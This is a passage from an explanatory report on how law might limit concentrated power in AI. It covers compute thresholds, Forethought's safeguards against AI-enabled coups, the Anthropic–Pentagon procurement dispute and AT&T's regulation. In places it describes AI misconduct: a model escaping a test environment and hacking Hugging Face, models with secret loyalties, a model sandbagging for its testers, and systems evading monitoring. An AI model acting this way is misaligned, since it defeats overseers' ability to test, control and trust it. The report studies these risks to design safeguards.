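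Market share also doesn't measure political influence. A firm with 10% of sales could have more influence in Washington than one with 40%, and that influence might even decide whether anyone applies the merger guidelines. The head of the Justice Department's competition division left in February 2026, amid reports of friction with the rest of the administration over particular cases. Mondaq warns companies planning politically sensitive mergers that people outside the agencies may also matter.

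Aoki (2026), an economist at Japan's competition authority, suggests looking at more than market shares. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* proposes a dashboard of six indices: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. The last would show whether a developer depended on a competitor for its chips. However, the weights on the six would differ between technologies and change over time. That is sensible for a market study, but under a law it would leave a company unable to know in advance whether a duty applied to it.

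### Can anyone measure power directly?

A more ambitious approach would measure power itself. In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed an index of how much power academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments have over one another in AI. They argue that a single figure for a company's "total power" would mean little, because power is a relationship between two parties.

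For each pair, the index would record six things about one side's power over the other, most of them taken from the political scientist Robert Dahl. If the pair is a technology company and a university, the company's bases are the resources it can draw on, such as money and compute. Its means are the ways it uses them, such as funding research or hiring professors. The scope is the decisions it can affect, such as what the university studies, and the degree is how much more likely it makes a particular decision. The last two are what each side loses through the relationship.

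The paper contains no scores. It covers only the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps that an OECD handbook recommends for building such an index. The plan for the remaining steps is to consult experts from all four groups in repeated rounds until their answers stop changing. The experts would choose the indicators, find data for them, and decide how to handle gaps in the data and whether a university's influence can be compared with a government's. Some indicators would be rough substitutes, such as counting press releases to measure influence over the political agenda.

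Even a finished index would make a poor trigger. It would depend on the judgement of experts, some of whom would work for the companies it measured. Kim and colleagues also limit the index to power that actors exercise, leaving out what political theorists call dispositional power, the capacities an actor has whether or not it uses them. A group that could seize a state but hasn't tried has mainly dispositional power. The index would record some of the group's resources as "bases", but not whether its members could use them without being stopped.

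The index would be better suited to tracking changes and informing debate, as Kim and colleagues intend, than to triggering a rule. If it showed power moving towards the technology sector year after year, a legislature would have a reason to write a rule with a simpler trigger.

### Compute thresholds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has one of the simplest triggers available. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many in a month. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

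SB 53 does well on most of the six questions, judging by the summary in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and every covered developer must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. The law protects employees who report such risks, which gives the state a source of evidence inside the company. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for such companies, but the state gains little power it could abuse, since these penalties are for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents.

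The trigger is weaker. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid progress in algorithms. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks the largest Claude models probably used more. If so, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer, but duties that apply to each frontier model would miss many of its products.

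This was foreseeable, since Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than the model before it.

In 2026 one of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 didn't cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

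A lower threshold might not be enough. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mainly covers stolen model weights, deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their own developers. It doesn't obviously include a hack that hurt nobody. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier bill in 2024, now wants to change the duty itself. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the change would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

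Training compute is a poor measure of power at any threshold. It measures the computation used to make one model, but not how many copies the developer can run. A company could own most of the world's chips and run billions of copies of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold. A rule about concentration should therefore count all the compute a company controls, as the 25% trigger does.

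### Replacing compute with a test of ability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a trigger closer to what a model can do. It is based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to Kaplan's (2026) summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would set limits based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

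Kaplan objects that the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Losses are also hard to compare between companies because, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into pieces.

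Kaplan would place independent evaluators inside the companies and use tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. This would describe a model far better than a count of operations, but it would also leave more to the evaluators' judgement and give whoever appointed the evaluators power over the industry.

Merger control suggests a compromise. Crossing an HHI threshold doesn't decide the case, because the companies can still present evidence. Likewise, a low compute threshold could trigger only a light duty, such as reporting a model and giving testers access to it, and the test results could trigger heavier duties. The low threshold would catch some harmless models, but the burden on their developers would be small. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret, so the state would need a way to verify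 them.

### Accident limits in nuclear power and aviation

In some industries, regulators set a limit on the risk itself. American and European aviation authorities expect any failure that would be catastrophic for a large airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the aviation figure applies to each type of failure separately, while the nuclear one covers every way the core could be damaged, whether or not anyone outside the plant is hurt.

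In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that their products are safe enough, and outsiders inspect them repeatedly. AI developers mostly set their own limits. SB 53 has made some of their duties binding, but still lets large developers write the risk plans they must follow.

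A government could take over that decision for some AI accidents. Setting a numerical limit on the concentration of power would be much harder. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, many of which they know from experience. Nobody has comparable records for AI-enabled coups, and plotters would adapt to safeguards. A law could limit the chance of a coup to one in a million per year, but no company or court could establish whether the limit had been met.

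## What rules would stop a small group from seizing power with AI?

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI-enabled coup, so a rule against one has to restrict the conditions that would make it possible. Forethought identifies three: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. One of its main proposals is to write limits on government use of AI into procurement contracts. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that idea.

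### How the three conditions arise

AI systems can become loyal to a leader without any plot. Leaders have legitimate authority, so developers must decide what a system should do when a leader's order conflicts with the law or ordinary ethics. Forethought imagines a company that trains AI systems to work as engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some employees want the systems to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers object that this would slow the work. Unless a law forbade it, the systems would then obey an order to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive.

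Secret loyalties are hard to train into an AI system today, partly because the work takes so much effort that colleagues would probably notice. Once AI systems do most of the research, there may be no colleagues to notice. Auditors could also miss a secret loyalty because their own AI was weaker than the company's, or because the company showed them too little, though Forethought doesn't assume that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one.

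Exclusive access to an AI model can develop even in a company with many competitors. Executives could demand a model without safeguards or monitoring because it would make them more productive, and officials could demand one for national security. If AI had replaced most of the company's researchers, few other people would need access.

Each condition makes the others easier to bring about. For example, a model secretly loyal to one person could deliberately underperform for everyone else, including its testers. That person would then have exclusive access to abilities nobody else knew existed. Forethought therefore proposes several overlapping rules, though it is unsure which would work best.

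### Forethought's rules one by one

**AI should follow the law.** Developers would train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone break it. They would write this rule into a model specification, a document they use in training that describes how their models should behave. The rule would work well against a general who openly ordered an attack on parliament, but coups are rarely that clear. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the courts may each claim to have the law on their side, and a leader could use AI to write a convincing legal justification. Some dangerous acts may also be legal, so Forethought would separately forbid AI systems to help anyone build a secret loyalty into an AI system or bypass a developer's security.

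Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, which would leave human troops to deal with any uprising. This rule is cruder than requiring the weapons to follow the law, but it doesn't require them to determine which side in a crisis is legitimate.

**No one should command too many military AI systems.** One way to divide command is to keep the existing hierarchy and put junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general could direct a large force only by persuading many people to pass on the orders. Another is to let large groups of weapons act together but require several officials to approve their orders. Bigger changes of plan would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. Either approach would slow an army down, so its commanders would resist it in wartime. Forethought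 would add an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. But whoever held the switch could disarm the country, so control of it would also need to be divided.

**Military AI should come from several suppliers.** If one supplier had corrupted its systems, the others could oppose them. Counting manufacturers isn't enough, because three drone makers that all used one developer's AI would share its hidden loyalties. A legislature could write the rule like this:

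> No more than 40% of the armed forces' autonomous weapons may run on or be designed with a single developer's AI. Every January, the defence ministry must give the legislature a count for each developer, and the national auditor must check the counts against contracts and a sample of weapons. While a developer's share is above 40%, the ministry may not buy more weapons that depend on that developer's AI. Only the legislature can waive this limit, by a vote and for at most 90 days.

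The 40% is only an illustration. The right figure depends on whether the remaining weapons could and would intervene.

**Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties.** They would need access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its full change history. If a company refused to give outsiders this much access, Forethought would accept a fully informed internal team working alongside outside auditors with less access.

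Companies can also make tampering harder. They can split development among separate teams and have several people review all the code. They can also calculate a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from a finished model's weights and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If someone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. This check would not detect a loyalty planted in the model before the company took the fingerprint.

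**Developers should share powerful capabilities, but how widely should depend on the capability.** Forethought proposes that the public should normally get AI that is good at strategy, while AI that is good at hacking should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Employees and auditors would get AI that can do AI research, so that nobody could use it alone to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. Military capabilities would stay restricted, and several government bodies would oversee them.

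Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. It briefed officials across several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, then offered it for defensive work. This gave more people access to the model, but no law required Anthropic to do it, and the company still decided who got access.

**Developers should disclose what their models can do and who uses them.** Their reports would cover unreleased models too, and would include what users do with the models and how much compute they use. The public might see only a redacted version, while employees, officials, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties would see more. The auditors would check that the redactions were justified.

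**The law should protect whistleblowers.** Employees need a secure way to report wrongdoing, and protection from retaliation, in case other disclosure rules fail. Whistleblowing becomes less useful as AI replaces employees, so Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Such a system would need a trustworthy recipient and a way to avoid reporting harmless questions, such as those from a novelist researching a plot.

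**Governments should avoid a single centralised AI project.** Outsiders would know too little to check such a project, and audits would need help from its own AI systems, which might themselves be secretly loyal. If other risks made one necessary, Forethought wants legislators and courts to oversee it, no single official to have too much power, and several organisations to sell access to its models. Several governments could also own it jointly, as governments once owned the satellite network Intelsat.

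For each rule, the table applies the six questions for an enforceable demand and lists the body that would act, the evidence available and the main gap.

| Rule | Who must act | What an inspector could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the law | Developers and government buyers | Refusals in realistic tests | A pass mark, and guidance for disputed orders |
| Divided command | Defence ministry | Who can give orders to how many weapons | A numerical limit and an independent enforcer |
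| Several suppliers | Defence ministry | Contracts and the weapons themselves | An agreed limit for each developer |
| Independent audits | Developers | Fingerprints, code reviews and auditors' access | A reliable test for secret loyalties |
| Shared access | Developers | Lists of users | A trigger, and a fair way to choose recipients |
| Disclosure | Developers | Reports, compared with auditors' findings | A wider duty to report internal use |
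| Whistleblower protection | Legislature and employers | Complaints and court cases | Protection for reports about seizures of power |
| No centralised project | Legislature | The project's budget and legal powers | A test of when centralisation is necessary |

The rules on disclosure, whistleblower protection and the use of several suppliers are closest to being enforceable, because an inspector can check documents, contracts and complaints without understanding how a model works internally. Parts of the audit rule, such as the duty to store fingerprints, are also close. The duty to follow the law, shared access and the limits on centralisation are still mostly principles.

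The rules for armies and governments are also hard to enforce, however well they are written. A state can fine a company, but a defence ministry that breaks its own rules may control the force needed to punish it. Legislatures can withhold money and courts can cancel contracts, but only if officials still obey them.

### What companies and legislators have adopted

Anthropic has gone furthest in writing such limits into a model specification. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. Belshaw writes in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* that the document compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and that Claude is meant to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks.

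Under the January 2026 version, Claude should also judge whether a person's power is legitimate by considering whether they are gaining it through a process widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These tests suit a constitutional crisis better than a bare duty to follow the law, but they leave a lot to the model's judgement. That version covers Anthropic's general-access models, but the company also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

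The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published. Human control helps against a disobedient model, but it doesn't help against a leader who uses an obedient model to seize power, unless the code also specifies which humans have control and what they may not order.

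These documents specify what a model should do but provide little outside enforcement. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a training tool that does not bind Anthropic or make it legally liable. Anthropic can also change the text. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi argues that it is too early to make amendment difficult, because circumstances will change and the document tackles very hard questions. That is reasonable for most of the text, but a leader who wanted a more obedient model would start by amending the passages on power. Requiring Anthropic to notify outsiders of any change to those passages would be a modest safeguard and would still let the company correct mistakes.

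Some whistleblower protection is already law. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. The protection covers breaches of the law and dangers from "catastrophic risk", which it defines mainly by the scale of the harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition might not cover an engineer's discovery that the chief executive had a private copy of the company's best model without safeguards. A legislature could fill the gap by adding secret loyalties and unauthorised access to the list of protected subjects.

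### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. It let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyber attacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

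In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that "lawful" was a weak limit because existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

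Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of sensitive government systems, if it didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

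Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Hegseth also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws.

The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that the company had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were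 "very close" to a new contract.

#### The August ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. The court also rejected the designation itself. The law in that case, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and the court found that Anthropic did not fit that description.

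Evidence about Anthropic's control over Claude mattered a great deal. The government first warned that the company might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. It dropped that claim because Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The remaining worry was that Anthropic might supply a corrupted update. But the Pentagon and cloud providers had to run security tests on each new version before anyone used it, and the government did not explain why those tests would be inadequate.

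The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to restrain it. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and the court found no sign that he had. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. The court stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but objected to the punishment that went with the choice.

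#### The September ruling

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applies to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even without bad motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

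The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand, but they also examined the evidence differently. The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It relied partly on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic later resolved the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude through training and future updates, even though the government had abandoned its claim about control after deployment.

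Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that this law also required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. In the meantime, the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its systems and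 its contractors' work for it, but Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic has no legal force.

### When a supplier's limits are themselves power

The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected leaders, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. If an army came to depend on one model, the supplier's terms of service could determine which operations went ahead. Many people might support Anthropic's two limits, but another supplier could refuse to let its model be used to investigate the supplier's own friends. Commanders in battle also need to know that a system won't unexpectedly refuse an order.

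The government also cannot easily see what a supplier has trained into a model. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A dishonest supplier could train secret loyalties into a model using the same access that an honest supplier uses to make a model refuse atrocities.

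Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon than these arguments suggest. It could refuse to sign a contract and could shape a model before delivery, but it could not switch Claude off afterwards. It stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could find other suppliers. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. The two uses that Anthropic refused are also among the most useful to someone planning a coup, who would need to watch opponents and replace soldiers who were reluctant to take part.

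A supplier's limits are safest when they are public and narrow, and when the supplier has no remote control over the model. A limit that required a phone call to the company during an operation, as Michael described, would give the company's executives far more power than a fixed ban known in advance.

The September ruling makes such limits risky even when they meet those conditions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials told the court no company could promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation. The majority's reasoning might also extend to a model trained to refuse illegal orders, since that training shapes what the product will do. If an order's legality is disputed, a secretary could treat the model's refusal as a security risk. Refusing a plainly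 illegal order should cause no conflict, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses.

### Could a leader simply remove the rules?

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. A president could repeal an order that divided military command, for example, and a chief executive could rewrite a model specification. Forethought gives several reasons to adopt the safeguards anyway. Some can't be changed without another party's consent, as when a government wants to change its supplier's terms of service. Other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. Safeguards that impose little burden and have clear reasons behind them are also harder to remove without arousing suspicion.

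Many people might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and even rules that can be removed could prevent that opportunity. Leaders also have a selfish reason to accept such rules while none of them knows who would win without them.

The Anthropic dispute is evidence against part of this reply. Having several suppliers makes a secret loyalty less dangerous, but it also makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses on principle. The government could escape the contract's limits without Anthropic's consent by buying from other companies, and it could make refusal expensive. In the California case, Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures took effect again.

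The dispute also supports Forethought's claim that other powerful groups would resist. A preliminary order from the California court blocked the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban for over five months before the final ruling. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This resistance limited how far the government could punish a company for refusing, though it didn't restore the contract.

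Congress could provide stronger protection by writing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into the law on military purchases. These limits would apply to every supplier, so a defense secretary could not avoid them by switching companies. Elected legislators would also have chosen them, which answers the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives. Forethought points out that laws are harder to establish than company policies but also harder to remove. A president might still break the law, but would need officials or soldiers willing to help, or machines that would follow the orders.

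## How was power over telecommunications limited, and would the same rules fit AI?

No law against an AI-enabled coup has yet been tested by a real attempt, whereas telephone regulation has a century of results, most of them concerning one American company, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T). AT&T owned the Bell System, which combined local telephone companies across the country, the long-distance lines between them, the factories of Western Electric and the research laboratory Bell Labs. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts AT&T's 1974 revenue at 1.7% of American GDP, a larger share than Apple's or Alphabet's in 2020.

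Regulators mostly wanted to limit AT&T's ability to decide who could use the telephone network, what they could connect to it and who could compete. Safety was a minor part of the argument because telephones were not especially dangerous.

### How AT&T became a regulated monopoly

In 1907 independent companies ran about half of America's telephones. AT&T bought many of these companies and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. It also took control of Western Union, the telegraph company. The Justice Department threatened to sue, and in December 1913 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general. In his letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T offered to sell its Western Union shares, stop buying direct competitors and let independents use its long-distance lines.

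The attorney general could enforce the promise only by reviving the threat of a lawsuit. AT&T did give up the telegraph, and the independents' customers could now call distant cities. But AT&T didn't have to connect its local customers with those of a competitor in the same town, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone still needed two telephones. The companies gradually divided the country into local monopolies. After Congress allowed telephone mergers that a regulator had approved in 1921, AT&T went back to buying independents, and by the 1930s it had about four-fifths of the country's telephones.

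The Communications Act of 1934 gave a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the job of enforcing common carriage. AT&T had to serve anyone who made a reasonable request, publish its prices, keep them reasonable and not discriminate unjustly between customers. The FCC could also order it to connect its lines with another company's. State commissions regulated local prices.

These duties reduced AT&T's power over individual customers. It could not, for example, cut off a newspaper for criticising it. The duties did much less for competitors. Anyone who wanted to build a new interstate line needed the FCC's permission, and the conditions that AT&T filed with its prices had legal force. One of those conditions banned customers from attaching anything to the network unless AT&T had supplied it.

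### Free patents in a closed market

Western Electric made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment, and AT&T's local companies bought from nobody else. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing manufacturers. It also wanted competitive bidding for equipment, and licences for AT&T's patents at reasonable rates.

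The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, was a powerful ally of AT&T. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the military's support won AT&T a pause in the antitrust case during the Korean War. A new attorney general then asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and it offered to license its patents. The secretary of defense wrote that losing Western Electric would harm the nation's vital interests, and the Justice Department dropped its demand that AT&T give up the company. Investors seem to have liked the bargain. In early 1954, as the two sides discussed a settlement, AT&T's shares rose to about 11% above what market movements would predict.

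The consent decree of January 1956, which a federal court could enforce, required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge, except to three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it. The decree also barred AT&T from every business except telecommunications. AT&T therefore kept its power over telephones but could not extend it into computing, even though its Bell Labs had invented the transistor. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the lawsuit with helping an independent American chip industry get started.

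About 58% of the patents were mainly useful outside telecommunications, so the decree offers an unusually good test of what free licensing does in different markets. Watzinger and colleagues took 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit and matched them with 70,180 patents from other owners. Each match came from the same year and technology class and had received the same number of citations before 1949. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so later citations are a rough measure of how much other companies used an invention. The researchers estimated:

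citationsᵢₜ = α + βₜ × Bellᵢ + year effectₜ + errorᵢₜ

Here i is a patent and t is a year. Bellᵢ is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for a match, so βₜ is the number of extra citations that the average Bell patent received in year t.

Until 1954 the two groups received almost the same number of citations. Bell's patents began to receive more in 1955, when companies could already expect free licences, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, citations by other companies rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in all. They rose by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but by only about 6% among large, established companies.

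Innovation did not increase in telecommunications. A newcomer could now use Bell's telephone designs for free, but the local Bell companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric. The published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), reaches the same conclusion about where innovation increased. Citations are imperfect evidence because patent examiners add some of them, but it's hard to see why examiners would have started favouring Bell's patents in 1955 and stopped in 1960.

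The right to a licence may have mattered more than its price. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms in 1952, and Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found that the technology then spread much faster. A later cut in royalties had no further effect. This suggests that small companies benefited mainly because they no longer had to negotiate with a much larger company.

### Opening the network to other people's machines

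Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, sold the Carterfone, a device that let a telephone caller talk to somebody on a two-way radio. AT&T said Carterfone users were breaking the ban on outside equipment. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban and ruled that customers could attach any device that didn't harm the network.

AT&T responded to the Carterfone decision by requiring customers to rent a protective connector from AT&T before they could attach another company's device. Change was slow, and in 1974, six years after the decision, Western Electric still had 82% of the equipment market. The right to attach outside devices had little practical effect until the FCC wrote technical standards. From the late 1970s, any manufacturer could register a device that met those standards, and customers could plug it into an ordinary socket. Answering machines, fax machines and modems followed.

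Computers raised a similar problem, because AT&T owned the lines that connected them. The FCC addressed it in three rounds of rule-making, the Computer Inquiries. The first, which ended in 1971, left data processing unregulated but required telephone companies to offer it through separate businesses. The second, in 1980, distinguished "basic" services, which carry information, from "enhanced" services, which process it. Basic services remained subject to common carriage. Anyone could sell enhanced services without permission, but AT&T had to do so through a separate subsidiary that bought lines on the same terms as its competitors. In 1986 the third inquiry replaced the subsidiary requirement with rules on accounting and equal access, and a federal appeals court twice found the FCC's reasons for the change inadequate.

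Under these rules, AT&T kept control of the lines but lost the power to choose which computer services people could reach. Early internet providers could connect customers over ordinary telephone lines without AT&T's permission.

### The break-up of 1984

By the early 1970s MCI and other newcomers were selling long-distance services over microwave links. They still needed AT&T's local networks to reach customers, and AT&T often refused to connect them. The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974. The Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration later pressed for a settlement, as the Defense Department had done before, but William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was determined to take the case to court. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to a break-up.

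On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional "Baby Bells". It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The Baby Bells had to give every long-distance company equal access and could not make equipment. This structural separation removed much of the motive for discrimination, because a Baby Bell with no long-distance service gained little by obstructing MCI.

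The effect on the equipment market was quick. Western Electric supplied 92% of the Bell companies' equipment in 1982 but only 58% in 1986. The number of American companies that made telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer found that after the break-up, patents in technologies where Bell was active rose by 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 a year, relative to similar technologies where it was not. Many people had feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs and slow innovation. Bell's own companies did file 24% fewer patents, but their number of important patents didn't fall. Research spending in the industry also rose sharply, which makes it less likely that companies were just patenting more of what they already did. The same method showed a 15% rise in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

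AT&T lost control of its competitors' access to customers, but each Baby Bell still had a monopoly over most local service in its region. For the next 12 years a federal judge, Harold Greene, decided which other businesses these companies could enter, which gave one official a lot of power over an industry.

### The 1996 Act and the return of the giants

Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It required local companies to connect with competitors, lease them parts of their networks and let customers keep their numbers when they switched. A Baby Bell that had opened its local network could sell long-distance service in its own region. The FCC and state commissions enforced these duties, but the Baby Bells fought the leasing rules in court. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down important parts of those rules, and the FCC abandoned the leasing terms that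 many newcomers depended on.

The Baby Bells were also buying each other, with regulators' approval. SBC, formerly Southwestern Bell, bought two of the others, then AT&T itself in 2005. It took AT&T's name and bought a third Baby Bell, BellSouth, the following year, so four of the original seven ended up under the AT&T name again. Verizon combined two more and acquired MCI.

The new AT&T has much less power over communications than the old one had. It no longer owns Western Electric or Bell Labs, and most households can use a mobile network or a cable company instead of its wires. Some of this competition came from new technology, but regulation also helped. When the FCC issued the first mobile licences, it offered two in each area and reserved one for a company other than the local telephone company.

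### Telephone rules for the AI industry

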